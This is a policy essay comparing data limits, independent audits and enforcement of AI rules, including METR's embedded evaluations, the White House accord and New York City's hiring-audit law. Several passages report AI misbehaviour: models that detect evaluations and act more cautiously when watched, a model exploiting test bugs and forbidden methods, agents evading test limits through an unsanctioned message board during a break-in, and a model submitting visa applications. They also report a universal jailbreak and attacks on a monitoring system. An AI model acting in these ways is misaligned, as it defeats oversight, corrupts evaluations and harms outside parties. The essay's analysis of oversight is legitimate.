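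With secure multi-party computation, the bank and the agency could calculate the rates without showing each other their records. Each would split its figures into random-looking pieces that add up to the real values, exchange some of the pieces, and calculate with them. Only the final totals would be readable. No single organisation would need to hold all the records, but the method doesn't detect false ones, and the two organisations have to agree on the questions beforehand. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could look at bills, test results and diagnoses until they understood why the scores were biased. A fixed calculation of how many patients of each race qualified would have told them much less.

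Totals can also expose individuals. If a town has only one applicant from a minority, a refusal rate of 100% reveals what happened to that person. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each published count. At a fairly strict setting, the noise might change a count by 10 people on average. That would shift the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 applicants, but by 20 points in a group of 50, enough to hide serious discrimination against the small minorities who may need the test most.

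Auditors can instead estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, the same inference that lets a system get around limits on its data. Chasalow and colleagues found that their version could measure disparities between groups about as precisely as existing methods. But estimated ethnicity is also sensitive data, and the errors are not random. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) cites research in which the mistakes of one such method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), varied with demographic and socioeconomic factors. If BISG misclassified mainly the richer members of a minority, who get more loans, it would distort the measured gap between groups.

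A simpler way to reduce the conflict is to collect sensitive data from only a sample of people. If a bank refuses 20% of one group and 25% of another, sampling 1,000 people from each is enough to measure the gap to within about 4 percentage points. A bank with a million customers could avoid recording ethnicity for nearly all of them. It would have to choose the sample at random and get most of those chosen to answer, because volunteers may differ from everyone else.

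For most consequential decisions, a random sample held by a third party looks like the best compromise. It would show whether a gap exists while exposing few people's data. If a gap appeared, investigators would probably need fuller records to find the cause.

### Harms that only one remedy can address

Only a data limit can prevent surveillance, leaks and later reuse. An employer that records its workers' messages and movements intrudes on their lives even if every decision it makes about them is fair. An audit can confirm that a company uses its data properly today, but the company may have a new owner or a new product next year. Even CIPL, which wants data minimisation interpreted flexibly, accepts that holding less data, and less sensitive data, significantly reduces exposure to cyberattacks.

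Only testing a system's results can reveal that it predicts the wrong thing, uses a postcode as a substitute for ethnicity, or makes more mistakes about one group than another. A system can have these faults even if it complies with every data limit. For frontier models, testing is also more practical, because the personal data are already in the model. A regulator can't easily make a developer remove one person's posts, but it can test whether the model will name an anonymous author and require the developer to prevent this. Desai and colleagues found that current models rarely refuse such requests.

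Lawmakers can apply different remedies to different kinds of data. A lender could delete browsing histories it doesn't need, keep ethnicity out of its scoring model, and still let an auditor use a protected sample to test the scores. The choice is harder for detailed records that might one day reveal a fault nobody suspects, because keeping them exposes everyone they describe to the risk of leaks, and they may never reveal anything.

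Better evidence would help with those cases. A lender or benefits agency could retrain its model with fewer and fewer types of data and publish each group's error rates at every step. Researchers could also build systems with known biases and give them to several audit teams, some with full records and others with only a sample, coded data or estimated ethnicity. Comparing how many biases each team found would show how much stronger data protection weakens an audit.

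The benefit of data limits is harder to measure, because nobody can count leaks that didn't happen. Researchers could start with Maryland, whose law limits collection more strictly than other states' laws do. They could compare how much data similar companies hold about people in Maryland and elsewhere, and how many records each breach exposes. If the differences were small, the law would not be providing the protection that justifies making systems less accurate and harder to audit.

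## Can auditors see enough and report freely?

An audit can fail because data is missing or because the company being audited interferes. The company usually chooses the auditor, decides which records and staff the auditor may see, and can often remove material from the report. Supporters of audits, such as Brundage and colleagues, think rules can address these problems. Sceptics expect audits to reassure people without finding much. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that presenting a weak check as a strong one looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

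### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most commercial audits, the company picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who is too critical may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. Some of the clearest evidence of this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment combined these changes to the audits, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

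An AI regulator could copy part of this by charging developers a levy and choosing the auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because no instrument measures a model's safety the way a probe measures soot in a chimney.

The nonprofit METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment of the company. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it acknowledges that AI companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. A company that pays METR no fee can still refuse it access for the next assessment.

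Auditors also have a conflict of interest when they check something they helped to design. If a consultancy writes a developer's procedure for approving new models and then audits that procedure, any fault it reports is its own. In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and Desai's proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation where appropriate, would probably suit an established firm better than a small research group. The warning about auditors who check their own designs is sound despite this commercial interest.

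Like Brundage and colleagues, Desai warns that a narrow audit can mislead readers. If an auditor reports only that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, a hospital may take this as approval of the whole product, even though nobody checked its medical advice. The auditor has said nothing false, and the developer has little reason to correct the hospital.

### Financial auditing before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

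Accountants faced the same problems a generation ago. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and many of its staff had permanent desks in Enron's headquarters. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts for years. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the relationship between American public companies and their auditors:

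- The auditor may not also keep the company's books, design its financial systems or carry out its internal audit.
- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and supervises the auditor, instead of the managers.
- The partner who leads the audit has to hand over to someone else after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year.

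The company still pays its auditor, but the act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

The evidence for these rules is mixed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, checked whether companies that bought more of the later-banned services from their auditors had to correct their accounts more often. They found no significant link for financial systems design or internal audit, so banning those two services may have done less good than Enron's collapse suggested.

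The evidence for inspection is stronger. Some countries refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether the PCAOB could inspect them. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a company might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls. But inspection did not make audits reliable. In 46% of the audits the PCAOB examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose some audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors can also cheat. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and in 2019 the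 firm paid a $50 million penalty.

This history suggests that AI auditors need someone to inspect them, as well as rules about whom they may work for. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. California's new register of AI auditors is a partial step towards this kind of oversight. Even a strict inspector would have a harder job than the PCAOB, because AI auditors have no agreed rules for judging safety comparable to the ones accountants use to determine profit.

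### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have mostly decided how much of their frontier models evaluators could see. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, including a version with fewer restrictions and the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

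Government testers have had similar difficulties. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

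Anthropic went further a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that these would cover security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

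OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An agreed scope gives each assessor a clear job and limits how many secrets it learns, but no assessor is responsible for finding faults that fall outside all four scopes.

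Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, whereas Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This objection is hard to dispute as long as the arrangement is voluntary. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

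Sharing an office could make this worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to talk to a company's staff, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who go to Friday drinks with staff may find it hard to criticise their new friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". This is a reasonable fear, given that Andersen's auditors had desks at Enron. Companies could reduce the danger by rotating evaluators, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for audit partners, but each new evaluator would have to learn how the company works.

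So far METR has been willing to criticise the companies it reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody could have tested that system from outside the company. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

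### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR had its best opportunity to show what access can achieve when it examined, between August 12 and October 29, 2026, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, a company may advance faster than outsiders can check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

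In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which came out on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published evidence comes from a score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, this score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

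An outsider would have struggled to reach this conclusion. Anthropic's staff used models that the company never released, and METR used the dates when staff got them to place them on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

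Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it was still less than twofold. In a confidential version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

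The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing alone does not prove that METR changed the company's mind.

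Readers cannot check most of this themselves. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered, but not what had been removed. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

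Earlier redactions seem to have done less damage. In October 2025, METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk justified on balance. After a 2026 pilot with four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from any exceptions it noted, the redactions had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, because what speeds up AI research is among the most valuable things a competitor could learn, and so companies have the most reason to redact evidence about it. Limiting redactions to "proprietary" information does not help much here, since nearly all of this evidence is proprietary.

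Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, by dropping a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this, and also that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. Because of this conflict of interest, a colleague who did not have it reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

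The redactions have led to a dispute between Anthropic and the British parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on November 27. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

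Byrne's request is reasonable, because keeping information from competitors does not require keeping it from everyone else. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar solution, in which the public gets a summary or redacted version while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the whole report. A second expert reader could then test METR's judgment. But each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and attackers do target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

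### Models that suspect a test

Even an auditor with full access and freedom to publish may measure the wrong thing, because a test predicts how a model will behave in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. If the model detects the test and behaves better, the auditor learns only how it behaves when observed.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour. But if a model always behaved well when it suspected a test, then at that rate only 40 of 1,000 test cases would show how it acts unobserved. If it did nothing wrong in those 40, its true rate of misbehaviour could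 still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. If it had not suspected a test in any of the 1,000 cases and had done nothing wrong, the limit would have been 0.3%.

Auditors cannot easily tell how much a model's suspicions about the user affect its answers. In August, the research nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes stated in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

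Models can also spoil a measurement by cheating. METR tried to estimate how many hours of skilled human work a software task could require before GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 50%. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Counting this cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

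Checking how models behave in real use would help. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests, and researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, paused access and used the failures to design new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Steinhardt objects that sampling real interactions does not let auditors anticipate new problems. That is a good reason to keep pre-deployment tests as well, especially for harms that would be unacceptable even once.

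Even when an auditor keeps its questions secret from the developer, the model may still recognise that they are a test. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers have described an evaluation with this kind of secrecy, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

Test awareness hardly affects audits of everyday decision systems. A credit-scoring model cannot detect that it is being tested, so an auditor who feeds it a thousand applications will see the scores it would give real customers, as long as the lender has supplied the version in use.

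### More models than auditors can check

METR estimates that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by about 60% during an eleven-week assessment like the one at Anthropic, so the auditor's first results may describe an older generation of models by the time the report comes out. Repeating tests automatically could keep some results current, but it wouldn't help with interviews or with judging an unfamiliar kind of evidence.

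Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. By this standard, two and a half people at Anthropic were far too few. Auditors have to recruit from the same small pool as the companies they examine, as the job offer to the METR employee illustrates.

The work is also concentrated in a few organizations. Between March and early November 2026, METR published at least nine reviews, evaluations or attack exercises on Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is now one of the embedded evaluators at both. This experience makes METR better at the job, but a kind of fault it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at two of the leading developers. Demand for audits will grow under the White House accord, and again in 2028, when Illinois starts to require them yearly. If new audit firms enter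 the market faster than they can train people, developers will find it easier to get a superficial audit.

### Comparing audits with later incidents

Some incidents can already be compared with what an auditor had said. In June 2026, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring had caught misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw this as a sign that OpenAI could detect catastrophic misalignment. The next month, OpenAI took nearly a week to trace a break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. According to a letter from the House of Commons (2026) science committee, the agents had got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. METR and Redwood Research later found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed up to July 21.

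This suggests that the monitoring deserved less confidence than METR gave it, and that three weeks of attacking the system revealed more than reading about the incidents it had caught. It does not prove METR wrong, because METR had been writing about catastrophic failures and had focused its own tests on the model's capabilities.

A register of audits could settle the dispute, which a single case cannot do. Auditors would record what they examined, what they could not see and how confident they were, before the outcome was known. After each serious incident, an investigator with access to the full report would look up what the auditor had concluded about the part that failed. Simply comparing incident rates at audited and unaudited companies would be misleading, because the companies with the riskiest models are likely to be audited most.

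If most incidents came from parts of a company that auditors had examined and approved, the sceptics would be right that audits reassure without finding much. If most came from parts auditors could not see, wider access would be worth pursuing. If auditors had given clear warnings that the company ignored, better audits would not have helped unless someone could make the company act on their findings.

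## Which remedies can be enforced?

A company that has ignored an auditor's warning is unlikely to act on it until ignoring it costs more than fixing the fault. Enforcement can impose that cost if four conditions hold:

- The duty is clear enough for a court or regulator to tell when a company has broken it.
- Someone can detect the breach.
- A body has both the legal power and the staff to act.
- The penalty is larger than the company's gain from the breach.

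Suppose an employer saves $100,000 a year by skipping a required audit, and the regulator catches one offender in 20. A $100,000 fine costs the employer only $5,000 on average. To deter the employer, the fine would have to exceed $2 million, or the regulator would have to catch far more offenders. Neither change helps if nobody can tell whether the employer needed an audit.

Each of the four remedies meets some of these conditions better than others:

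| Remedy | Is the duty clear? | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Who can act, and how? | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A duty to answer appeals is clear; "meaningful" review is disputable | Applicants notice silence, but not a reviewer who approves everything | Colorado's attorney general; EU data protection authorities | Good for the right to appeal, poor for the quality of review |
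| Data limits | Bans are clear; "necessary" data is disputable | Rarely, because the company holds the data | EU authorities, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; the FTC, with deletion orders | Good for bans, poor for data minimisation |
| Independent audits | Clear if the law fixes who needs one | Easily, if the law requires publication | New York City, up to $1,500 a day; Illinois, up to $3 million for a repeat violation | Good for holding an audit, poor for its thoroughness |
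| Accountability mechanisms | Reporting deadlines are clear; "incident" and "fault" are disputable | Easily for visible injuries, rarely for hidden harm | Courts, with compensation; regulators, for missing reports | Good for serious, visible harm, poor for the rest |

An unanswered appeal or a missing audit is easy to prove, because an outsider can check it without the company's help. It is much harder to prove that a reviewer never read the files or that an auditor asked only easy questions. Lawmakers who want an enforceable rule therefore tend to require paperwork, even though careless companies can produce it too.

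### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments think companies can do better than this, and sooner. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July 2026, but it starts only in 2028. The companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 agreed to hire auditors within about three months.

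Companies can also revise a promise more easily than a legislature can amend a law. METR estimates that the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test written into a statute may be out of date before the statute applies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that advances in technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

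Developers know their own systems best. President Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. A regulator has to write one rule that covers every developer, while each developer can put its checks where its own models have failed. Companies may also show invited reviewers things that they would hide from a prosecutor. METR got access to Anthropic's internal data by agreement, when no law required Anthropic to give it to anyone.

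There are no agreed standards for auditing a frontier developer, so legislators who passed a law now would have to guess at them. If several companies first try different auditors and methods, a later law can require the methods that found real faults. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, says the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

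The case for letting companies experiment before legislating is much stronger for frontier models than for everyday decision systems. In hiring, for example, American regulators have used the same rule of thumb to compare hiring rates across groups since 1978, so legislators would learn little by waiting for employers to experiment. In both settings, a company can drop a promise once it becomes expensive, which may be when the public most needs the company to keep it.

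### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

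1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they act as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
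4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Like the structure that Sarbanes-Oxley requires for company accounts, this one puts a board committee above the auditors, but it has no public body to inspect them. The phrase "operating as intended" also leaves the standard largely to the company. If a developer intends its monitoring to catch only the crudest misbehaviour, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works. None of the four steps sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, or requires it to publish the auditor's findings.

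The accord also contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who signed it, called it a start, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another signatory, did too. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that self-policing deserves so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm.

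Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to. This makes the accord easier to keep, but keeping it is weak evidence that it had any effect. Anthropic, for example, already worked with METR. An audit would be a bigger change at a company that had never allowed outside evaluation.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a White House statement:

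- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for its controls. It will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no date for finishing an audit. The auditors could also start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Each company will write its own standards, so an auditor who finds them too weak will need the freedom to say so.

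The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, could put pressure on companies that fall short. In October it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that a test model of Anthropic's had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes, and one of them, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report incidents. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Companies therefore do not know what will happen if they fail to report an incident.

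### New York City's hiring law

A binding duty can also be easy to ignore. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post information about the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It requires the employer to test the tool and disclose the result.

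Few employers have disclosed anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posts no audit may use no automated tool, may use one the law doesn't cover, or may be violating the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Employers make this judgment themselves and don't have to report it. An employer can therefore decide that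 its recruiters give more weight to interviews than to the score, post nothing, and look the same from outside as an employer with no tool. The study's term for this is "null compliance".

The same discretion may make the published results look better than they should. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may well have been fair, but an employer with a bad ratio had an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and still produce results that can't be compared.

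New York City relied heavily on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Consumer Reports concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The city received two complaints about the law in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, received 2,494 complaints about workers' rights in 2025 alone, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*.

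In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". Three-quarters of the test calls in the comptroller's review did not reach the right office, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one compliance problem among 32 companies, but state auditors found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies. The law's vague scope was therefore only part of the problem, since a more thorough regulator could find many more apparent breaches under the same law.

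The fines are small unless they accumulate. They start at $500 and can reach $1,500 a day for continuing violations, according to aiauditsusa.pages.dev's *Local Law 144 statistics*. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe almost $550,000. If the city caught one such employer in 17, the average fine across all such employers would be about $32,000, though those the city never reviewed would pay nothing.

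The department may become more effective. At the end of 2025, its labour office had 13 investigators to enforce all the worker protection laws it covers. Since then, the city has increased the department's budget and staff and added a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus.

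### Colorado's notices and the EU's delay

Colorado's new act makes an employer's judgment about its own tool easier to challenge. According to Byte Back (2026), deployers must tell people before using a covered system. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to explain the decision, the system's role and the right to human review. A vague reference to "internal standards or policies" would not count as a reason under the draft rules. A rejected candidate would have a document to compare with the law, and the attorney general could compare explanations from different employers.

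An employer could still decide that the act doesn't cover its tool and send nothing, so the attorney general would have to find out that the tool exists. But Colorado's draft presumption of influence would make the employer show that the score didn't influence its decision, while in New York the city has to work out how much weight the employer gave the score.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a candidate who gets no explanation depends on one office that also has to cover lending, housing, insurance and public benefits. The state's consumer protection statute, which contained the 2024 law, allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If each missing explanation counted separately, an employer that failed to send 1,000 of them could owe $20 million. A cure period gives companies time to correct a breach before they face a penalty. This is fair to a small firm that has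 misread a new law, but it also lets a company put off complying until it gets a warning.

The timetable may also weaken early enforcement. The act applies from January 1, 2027, whether or not the rules are final. In October, business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their request is reasonable, because a company cannot easily train reviewers to a standard the state is still writing. The duties to give notice and explain decisions are in the act itself, so the attorney general could reasonably enforce those first.

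In the EU, the penalties are much heavier, but the main duties have not taken effect. A company that breaks the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules for systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendment that widened the exception for bias testing postponed them to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

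The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Clearer standards would make breaches easier to prove, so the delay may eventually help enforcement. Until then, people rejected by a hiring tool have to rely on older laws, such as the GDPR and the rules against discrimination. Companies have also seen that a deadline can move, so some may put off the work again as December 2027 approaches.

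### The FTC and export controls

Governments can already act against AI companies under existing laws. The FTC can investigate any unfair or deceptive business practice, including a false claim about safety. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun that summer and reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

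The FTC could also give voluntary commitments some legal force. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models and then doesn't hire one, the FTC could treat the statement as deception, much as it did when Everalbum broke its promise to delete photos. This works best for specific promises, because the agency could prove that a company had no auditor by a certain date but would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

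However, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. Investigations can also take years, and the agency's priorities change with its leadership. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

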